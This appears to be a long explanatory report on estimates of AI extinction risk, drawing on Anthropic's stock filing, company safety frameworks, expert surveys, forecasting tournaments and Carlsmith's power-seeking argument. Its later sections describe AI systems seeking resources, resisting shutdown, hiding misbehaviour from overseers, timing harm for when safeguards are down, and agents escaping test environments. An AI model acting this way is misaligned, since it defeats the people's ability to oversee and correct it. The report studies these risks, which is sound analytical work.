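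In its stock filing, Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business. Lost revenue is the only consequence of such an incident that securities law clearly requires the company to describe, even though it would matter little to the people harmed.

The SEC doesn't check whether the danger from AI is acceptable. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgment on the accuracy or adequacy of the prospectus. The SEC's job is to see that investors get the information and can decide for themselves whether to buy, whereas a nuclear regulator reads a safety analysis to decide whether a reactor may run.

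### The November amendments

Companies usually amend an S-1 several times before selling shares. Anthropic's early November amendment added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The amendment also put the company's commitments to buy computing power at $895.4 billion, which gives it a strong reason to keep selling more capable models.

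On November 10 Anthropic disclosed that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. A company can meet that threshold by observing such a speed-up or by expecting one. Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had seen current models do.

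Although this is a forecast, it is a firmer statement than the sentence about existential risk. Anthropic reported in October that people were concerned about advanced AI. In a November document that its directors could have to defend in court, it said it expected the process behind much of that concern to occur.

Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reported that investors still bought 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range Anthropic had given on November 17, raising $81.3 billion. The stock closed its first day 17% higher. A share price is nearly useless as a measure of extinction risk, even of how likely investors think extinction is, because shares, bonds and cash would all be worthless afterwards. Someone who takes the risk seriously therefore saves nothing by leaving the money in a bank.

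### What the other companies disclose

Before Anthropic, few if any public companies had suggested that their technology could cause human extinction, according to The Straits Times. Mills called Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes.

SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed five months earlier, covers risk factors on pages 26 to 64, according to its contents page. The AI warnings that attracted attention were about xAI's chatbot, Grok. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes a passage on features called "Spicy" and "Unhinged", which produce less restrained output. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters that SpaceX also warned that investigations into sexually abusive imagery made with xAI's tools could result in the company losing access to some markets. These harms are much milder than the outcome Musk, who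 controls SpaceX, has estimated in his p(doom).

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta publish risk factors in their annual reports. Microsoft told investors in 2018 that AI algorithms may be flawed and that datasets may contain biased information. Alphabet warned in its report for the same year that AI products could raise ethical, technological and legal challenges that might hurt its brands. By their reports for 2024, the three companies had expanded these passages to cover harmful content, new regulation, lawsuits and the possibility that large AI investments would not pay off. The companies wrote about damage to their businesses and did not warn of extinction. Yet Hassabis, who heads a laboratory owned by Alphabet, and Microsoft's Scott signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

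Lawyers at these companies may consider extinction too speculative to be material. They may also have noticed that leaving it out is legally safe because, as noted above, no one would be left to sue if it happened. Either way, the omission is poor evidence that a company's leaders are unworried.

OpenAI's risk factors are not public. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported, and by late October Parekh expected the offering in 2027. Years earlier, OpenAI had advised private investors to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI.

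### Safety policies and their thresholds

Developers also describe risk in safety policies, which they write for regulators, customers and the public. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless reduced. Industrial safety uses similar vocabulary. A tolerability limit is the level of risk above which a regulator will not let an activity continue, and it is often expressed as a probability of death. The AI companies mostly chose capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards.

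The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It lists abilities that could lead to such harm. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 could. Staff test the model for signs of that ability, and if they find it, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before release. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it needs safeguards during development as well.

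No one has to estimate the probability that thousands of people die, and the definition of severe harm does not distinguish between a disaster that kills 5,000 people and one that kills everyone. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish such policies and sets a lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

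Some policies contain numbers. In August 2025, xAI set a limit of less than 50% on the rate at which its model gave dishonest answers in a test called MASK. This rate measures the model's behavior, and nobody knows how to convert it into a risk of death.

Capability thresholds have a counterpart in industrial regulation. European law on major chemical accidents places extra duties on any site that stores more than a certain amount of a dangerous substance, such as 10 tonnes of chlorine, however likely or unlikely a leak is. A threshold based on the hazard is easy to check and works even when the probability is unknown. Anthropic used one this way in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. The Netherlands combines storage thresholds with a limit on the yearly risk of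 death, but AI developers generally have only capability thresholds.

### Marginal risk

Many of the policies rely on marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what people could already do without it. Suppose a novice who tries to make a biological weapon succeeds once in 10,000 attempts using textbooks and the internet, and once in 1,000 with a chatbot's help. The model's marginal risk is the difference, 9 in 10,000 per attempt. Multiplying that by the number of attempts each year and the deaths from each success would give the additional expected deaths per year. Developers test for something like the marginal risk per attempt, but rarely publish estimates of the number of attempts or the deaths from each success.

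A developer can reasonably leave out information found in any library when it measures the risk its chatbot adds, but also leaving out what other companies' chatbots provide can hide a large increase in total risk. Once one developer has released the model in this example, a second model with the same ability adds almost no risk, because an attacker could use the first. Five developers could each report a marginal risk near zero while an attacker's chance of success was ten times what it had been before any of them released a model. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows a version of this reasoning. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

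Competition has weakened other promises too. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. TIME reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge, reasoning that stopping alone would not help if competitors carried on. Mowshowitz found the same position in the S-1, where Anthropic treats slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together.

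### How an outside evaluation scored the policies

Stelling, Murray and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), compared the policies of twelve companies with risk management in industries where failures kill people. They graded each written policy against 65 criteria they had drawn up in four groups: how a company identifies risks, analyzes and evaluates them, treats them, and governs the process.

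The totals ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve substantially without new ideas. Almost none of the companies set a quantitative limit on the risk they would tolerate, specified a capability at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for risks nobody had thought of yet.

The evaluators graded written policies, which a company may ignore or exceed. They also work with SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter risk management, and their criteria favor the methods of older industries. A developer could fairly object that a quantitative limit is pointless if nobody can calculate whether a model meets it. This doesn't excuse the other two failures, because a company can name a stopping point or organize a search for unknown risks without calculating probabilities.

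### Tobacco and oil

The tobacco industry, by contrast, publicly denied evidence of harm. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the medical literature and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In January 1954 the leading American cigarette makers published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in hundreds of newspapers, claiming that there was no proof of such a link and that they believed their products were not harmful to health. They continued to make such claims for decades, and in 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

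Exxon's record is similar, though the company disputes this reading. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) found that about 80% of the company's internal documents that took a position acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by humans, compared with 12% of its newspaper advertorials. With Rahmstorf, they later found that 63% to 83% of the global warming projections Exxon's scientists made from 1977 to 2003 were accurate.

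New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil under a state securities law, accusing it of misleading investors about the future costs of climate regulation. ExxonMobil won in 2019, but the judge wrote that his ruling did not absolve it of responsibility for contributing to climate change, because the case was about what the company had told investors. An oil company can satisfy securities law while doing a great deal of harm to everyone else, and Chakravorti makes the same complaint about Anthropic.

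Unlike the tobacco companies, AI developers have mostly been open about the danger. Their leaders and researchers warn of extinction in public, and Anthropic put a weaker version of the warning in its prospectus. This openness is weak evidence that the warnings are true, though some people argue that a company would not run down its own product for nothing. Anthropic sells itself as the responsible developer, and its warnings have not kept customers or investors away. AI developers also lack measurements of the harm itself, which the tobacco and oil companies had. Teague, for example, was summarizing studies of people who already had cancer.

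Admitting a danger can also help the company that admits it. The United States has required health warnings on cigarette packets since 1966, and cigarette makers later used the federal labeling law as a defense against smokers' lawsuits. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court agreed that the law blocked some claims that the companies should have given stronger warnings.

### Insurance and the nuclear cap

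In another S-1 passage with a close industrial parallel, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. This must refer to disasters that leave survivors, because insurance requires people to file and pay claims.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies.

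Nuclear power companies had the same problem in the 1950s. Insurers had almost no accident records and would cover only $60 million per plant. In 1957, WASH-740, a study for the US government, estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act the same year. The act added $500 million in government coverage to the private insurance and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, less than a tenth of the estimated property damage.

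The arrangement still exists in a larger form. Operators now buy $500 million of insurance for each site, and after a bigger accident they must all contribute to a common fund, which raises the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if that runs out. For comparison, the Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost about $190 billion. Critics call the cap on liability a subsidy, since operators do not pay for the worst accidents they could cause. Its defenders reply that victims of a serious accident can get paid without proving negligence.

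The law doesn't cap AI developers' liability or require them to buy such insurance. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so even a firm as large as Anthropic has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would kill a million people or a billion. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making developers pay in advance. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been an enormous one, courts would add punitive damages in proportion to the uninsurable risk the developer had taken. A judge would then need a numerical estimate of that risk, and neither the stock filings nor the safety policies contain one.

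## Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Surveys and forecasting tournaments produce numerical estimates of the risk, and they include far more people than the few insiders who posted estimates in September 2026. But many of the newer ones were about something other than extinction.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could favor either policy out of concern about jobs or cyberattacks, for instance, while thinking extinction very unlikely.

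In June 2026, a team at MIT published *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, including discrimination, fraud and weapons. The survey used the Delphi method, in which panel members see the group's answers and can then revise their own. For 18 of the risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 85%, so the experts evidently had in mind disasters much smaller than human extinction.

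More useful figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project in which the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the answers from May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive, or over 800 million, die within five years.

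It asked the question twice, for two different futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert, meaning the one in the middle when all the answers are put in order, gave these probabilities:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
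| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute also asked about catastrophes of that size from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the probability of one by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. For catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, then, these experts think the risk from AI is comparable to the risk from all other global dangers combined, and greater if AI improves quickly.

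Forecasters disagreed about whether an AI disaster would become that severe. Some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into acting first. Both experts and superforecasters thought such accidents were likely, with the median expert giving a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050.

Wording has also caused problems in LEAP. In the first round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict how their colleagues would later judge the pace of AI progress, but reported the answers as if they were ordinary probabilities. It corrected the report after a blogger, titotal, pointed out the difference, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

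Researchers give a different impression when they can answer in their own words. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" and concluded that the existential threat was not the main worry for most of them (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). But that question mostly elicits what comes to mind first. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may well worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

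Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and about a tenth responded. Most respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and acquiring resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or people who find the subject implausible may not read about it.

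### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 it still described the 2024 results as "coming soon". The figure that journalists quote most often, a 5% chance of extinction, comes from an earlier survey.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, found about 20,000 email addresses, and offered $50 for taking part. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) replied.

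Each respondent got one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
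| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. Depending on the question, 41% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

The median probability given for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. The groups were random, so the likely explanation is that naming a specific cause made the disaster easier to picture.

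The phrase about disempowerment matters even more here, because it covers a world in which people survive under the permanent control of machines. Katja Grace, who wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ*, acknowledges there that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, since several respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments. The survey therefore measures something close to existential catastrophe, and the figure for extinction alone could be 4% or 0.5%.

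Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, about 14 months apart, the researchers' forecast for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment did not change. Someone who had worked out the risk from a model of how AI develops would probably have changed their estimate when the forecast left 13 fewer years to prepare.

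### Wording and non-response

Karger and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect of wording in an experiment on college graduates. One group, asked simply for the probability that AI would cause extinction, gave a median answer of 5%. Another group, asked to answer in the form "1 in X" and given examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning at 1 in 300,000, gave a median of 1 in 15 million.

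Grace replies that researchers who meant a tiny number would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of others, although they must have come across other rare risks while doing so. This is a fair defense of the researchers, who are used to numbers, but it doesn't settle what a percentage means to someone who has never had to give one for an event of this kind.

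Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many skeptics also declined, the survey's estimate of the risk would be too high.

AI Impacts took several steps to limit this. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people can have quit when extinction came up. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5%, so the figure did not come from people who were already strongly worried about AI.

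None of this shows what the 85% who didn't respond think. If half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, but only 40% of the nonrespondents would have, the share across the whole field would be 41.5%, and the true median would be somewhat below 5%. The median would fall below 1% only if the two groups differed much more.

Selection bias can be very large when people attend an event because the subject interests them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the discussion at a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, the median answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was in the 40% to 60% range. The organizers had altered the wording slightly and two years had passed, but much of the tenfold gap between the audience and the survey's respondents is probably due to who chose to attend.

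### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Surveys about AI alone don't show how it ranks against other dangers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which the same people estimated the risks from several dangers, including AI. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other threats to humanity.

The tournament ran from June to October, with four stages:

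1. Participants made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. They joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers combined these into mixed teams, which argued further.
4. Each team read another team's arguments, and everyone gave final figures.

The organizers offered prize money for persuasive explanations and for accuracy. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so on the long-run questions the organizers rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say.

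Here, a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means a fall in the world population to 5,000 or fewer. The table gives the median probabilities of each by 2100. The specialist figures for AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens come from experts in each field, whereas the same superforecasters assessed every risk.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, specialists | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists |
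|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill practically everyone. Their median forecasts imply that roughly one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes. Coxon's claim and Gizmodo's objection to it are compatible in the same way.

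The specialists' extinction figure for AI is eight times the superforecasters' and about five times the specialists' own figure for nuclear war. The two groups disagreed far less about how AI compares with nuclear war than about the size of the danger. They also disagreed about how AI compares with engineered pathogens, with the specialists putting the risk from AI at three times the risk from pathogens and the superforecasters at 38 times.

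The specialists' medians imply that one AI catastrophe in four would end in extinction. If progress is rapid, the 10% risk of catastrophe that LEAP's experts gave in 2026 would then correspond to a 2.5% risk of extinction by 2100. This rough calculation combines two different panels, but it suggests that expert opinion has not moved very far since 2022.

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organizers' summary, describes both the experts and the superforecasters as having "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". Participants argued for four months, some with a financial incentive to do so, but few changed their minds. One possible reason is that the two groups came from different circles. According to the full report, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

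The Forecasting Research Institute later ran another study with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptical group's was 0.12%. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was an independent finding that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

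The skeptics and the concerned group gave much closer estimates for the next thousand years. The skeptics put the chance that AI would severely damage humanity in that time at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These estimates included outcomes short of extinction. Much of the disagreement was apparently about how soon such damage could happen.

### Toby Ord's ranking

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. His total for all causes was 1 in 6.

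Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, compared with about five times in the tournament. Part of this difference must come from the definition, since Ord's AI figure also covers outcomes in which people survive but lose control. Nuclear war has no obvious equivalent, because survivors can rebuild. Ord warned that each estimate could easily be a factor of three too high or too low. His ranking is one well-informed person's judgment, and many of the people who later gave similar figures had read his book.

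### How the forecasters have done since

The blog post *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023) sided with the superforecasters because they have often beaten specialists at prediction. Their predictions about AI, however, have been poor.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament's short-term forecasts with what had happened. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the AI specialists at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of extinction risk.

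The superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on the Mathematical Olympiad, which is a good reason to raise their 0.38% estimate, though it is hard to say by how much. Suppose one of them had multiplied a 10% chance that AI becomes powerful enough this century by a 3.8% chance that such an AI kills everyone. If powerful AI now looks certain, the estimate rises to 3.8%, slightly above the specialists' figure. But neither a mathematics medal nor a job at an AI developer has much bearing on the second number, so the specialists could have been right about the speed of progress and still wrong about what a powerful AI would do.

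LEAP's experts made a similar adjustment when they put the risk of catastrophe five times higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by five gives 1.9%. With either adjustment, a superforecaster who accepts that AI is arriving early could reasonably end up within a factor of two of the specialists, and both would still be far below Hubinger's "more than 10%" in ten years.

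The superforecasters' near-term figures look harder to defend. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives their estimate of extinction from AI by 2030 as 0.0001%, or one in a million. Such confidence requires being almost sure how fast the technology will advance, which the superforecasters turned out not to know.

### What the public thinks

Ordinary Americans give more alarming answers than either group. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 US adults, taken on September 13–15, 2026. Of those polled, 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. The poll began five days after Coxon's resignation, during a week of heavy news coverage of it.

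But an earlier poll had similar results. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% said it was "somewhat" or "very" likely that AI would destroy humanity (SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026)). So the September news can't be the only reason for the high figures.

None of these answer categories has a number attached, so one person may use "moderate risk" to mean 1% and another 30%. The Politico poll used the phrase "could destroy", so people may have said yes merely because they thought it possible.

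LEAP instead asked members of the public for percentages. They gave a 35% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, about half the figure that experts and superforecasters gave. This is hard to reconcile with poll answers that AI is likely to destroy humanity, since that outcome would far exceed LEAP's threshold. The polls questioned different people and set no deadline, which may explain some of the difference. A more likely explanation is that many poll respondents use "likely" to express how worried they are rather than a particular probability.

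Polls are more informative about what people want done. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted it to continue. About half believed that AI leaders who warn of extinction are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

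## Arguments and scenario studies on how AI could kill everyone

Many of the people who give a high probability of extinction rely on some version of the same argument about loss of control. It has four premises:

1. AI systems will become better than people at the kinds of work that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that differ from what people want.
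3. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without getting switched off, so such systems will tend to seek power.
4. People will be unable to stop them or undo the result.

If all four hold, people permanently lose control of their future. Extinction requires a further step, because a system that controls the world might still leave people alive.

Carlsmith set out the argument in detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), some years before he joined Anthropic. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the case to a wider public in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The premises are much the same, but Carlsmith's first estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2070 was about 5%, while Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence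 with methods like today's.

### The case for each premise

Carlsmith starts from the fact that people have transformed their surroundings far more than any other species, which he attributes largely to their ability to plan, learn and cooperate. Human brains have physical limits that computers don't share. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts.

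Some writers add that people control what happens to chimpanzees because people are smarter. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are smarter than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also did not steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

The premise about capability has several critics. Cal Newport doubts that agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can become superintelligent on their own, because the models' abilities are too uneven. The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the idea that AI will improve itself at an explosive pace. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take that idea seriously but list Thorstad's paper among what may be the strongest arguments against it.

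Both objections apply better to Yudkowsky and Soares than to Carlsmith, who does not assume explosive self-improvement. His argument only requires systems that make plans, understand what they would gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the premise about goals by pointing out that engineers grow AI systems rather than design them. Engineers understand the training process, but not the billions of numbers it produces, and they have no way to write a goal directly into those numbers. The book compares this to evolution, which shaped people to seek out energy-rich food. People ended up liking sweetness for its own sake and invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy.

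Carlsmith gives an example closer to present practice, in which a developer who penalizes a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that get caught. LeCun rejects this premise, at least for current systems, because he thinks the agents that broke out of their test environments did what their developers had asked.

The tendency to seek power follows from planning and does not require malice. A system told to prove theorems could seek extra computers because they would let it prove more, and resist being switched off because it could then prove none. The tendency should be weak in a system whose goals cover only the next few minutes, and it does not show in one that does not know its own situation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore lists as a precondition that some systems know they are AI systems and can tell training from real use.

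AI differs most from an industrial hazard in that an AI system might plan to cause harm. Carlsmith writes that the damage from a reactor meltdown is passive, and that nuclear contamination, though hard to clean up, isn't trying to spread. An engineer can estimate how often a valve and its backup will fail together because neither failure is planned. An AI system that makes plans might wait to act until a backup safeguard is out for repair, in which case failure rates recorded in ordinary operation would be of little use for estimating the risk.

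Carlsmith is least confident that people will be unable to correct the problem. He expects "warning shots", in which weaker systems misbehave first in ways that people can contain. A frightening incident could lead to recalls, new laws or an international ban, much as high-profile nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, perhaps too few in his view. Most countries have also not pursued human cloning.

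But he thinks it would be a mistake to count on this. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, a consensus began to form in the 1980s, and emissions are still a problem. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which misbehavior people would detect, so fewer incidents could mean either that developers have solved the problem or that the systems have learned to hide their misbehavior.

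Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic because they think people get only one attempt. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach once it has left. Methods that work on a system too weak to escape may fail on the first one strong enough to escape, and nobody could then repair that system. Carlsmith answers, roughly, that there may be many systems of intermediate strength, and people could use well-behaved ones to guard against the others. Who is right depends a good deal on how quickly capabilities grow.

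### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith broke the argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each one on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the steps above | Probability that all steps so far happen |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
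| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but look attractive to use, are much easier to build than systems that would not | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
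| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation does not assume that the steps are independent. The probability that two things both happen is always the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and the same rule extends to six:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Engineers multiply probabilities in much the same way when they use fault trees to analyze accidents. Many of their inputs come from records of equipment failures, while all six of Carlsmith's inputs are his own judgments.

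The trillion-dollar step would already be a more costly disaster than Chernobyl, which Carlsmith puts at about $770 billion, or Hurricane Katrina, which he puts at about $160 billion. He still thought it more likely than not that people would recover from such damage before it led to permanent disempowerment.

Carlsmith's two 40% figures are probably the hardest to estimate. The result would be 20.6% if both were 80%, and 0.3% if both were 10%. Two people who agree on the other four steps could therefore reach answers that differ by a factor of 64. When Carlsmith tried low and high values throughout, he got a range from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

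In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Progress in AI could justify an increase of about that size without any new evidence that AI systems are dangerous. Companies are already spending enormous sums on systems that plan and act, so someone today might set the probabilities of the first two steps at 100%, which gives an overall estimate of 9.9% if the other probabilities stay the same.

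Spread over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, 5.1% is about 0.11% a year. That is roughly a tenth of the yearly figure for Hubinger's lower bound and about 1,000 times the Dutch limit on the risk of death near a hazardous installation. If only one in ten such catastrophes killed everyone, the risk of death would still be about 100 times the limit.

### Does splitting the argument bias the answer?

Yudkowsky has called this way of estimating the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People are reluctant to give any single step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to push the product down even when the conclusion is likely. If the correct probability of each of six steps is 95%, the correct product is 74%. A cautious person who puts each step at 80% gets 26%, although each estimate is only 15 points too low.

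It is also hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Anyone estimating whether misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity is supposed to picture a world where it has already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions. In that world, governments have presumably failed at several things they are now expected to do well, and someone who forgets this will underestimate the probability.

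Carlsmith discusses both problems and adds a third, that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his steps were false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He therefore regards the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI and would add a percentage point or two.

As a check, he rewrote the argument with three steps. He gave a 65% probability to the technology becoming possible, 35% to safe systems being much harder to build, and 20% to the resulting disempowerment. Multiplied together, these come to 4.6%. He also wrote versions in which each step was a reason why things would go well. These checks don't tell us much, because he had already spent a long time with the six-step version and had tried to make his numbers consistent.

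Giving one number for the whole argument can err in the opposite direction, because a vivid story can make people forget how many things have to go wrong. The objection is a good reason to distrust a low probability reached by multiplication, but it doesn't support any particular higher number. Carlsmith also acknowledges that most people he discusses the subject with are worried about it, and that he found this difficult to correct for.

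### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

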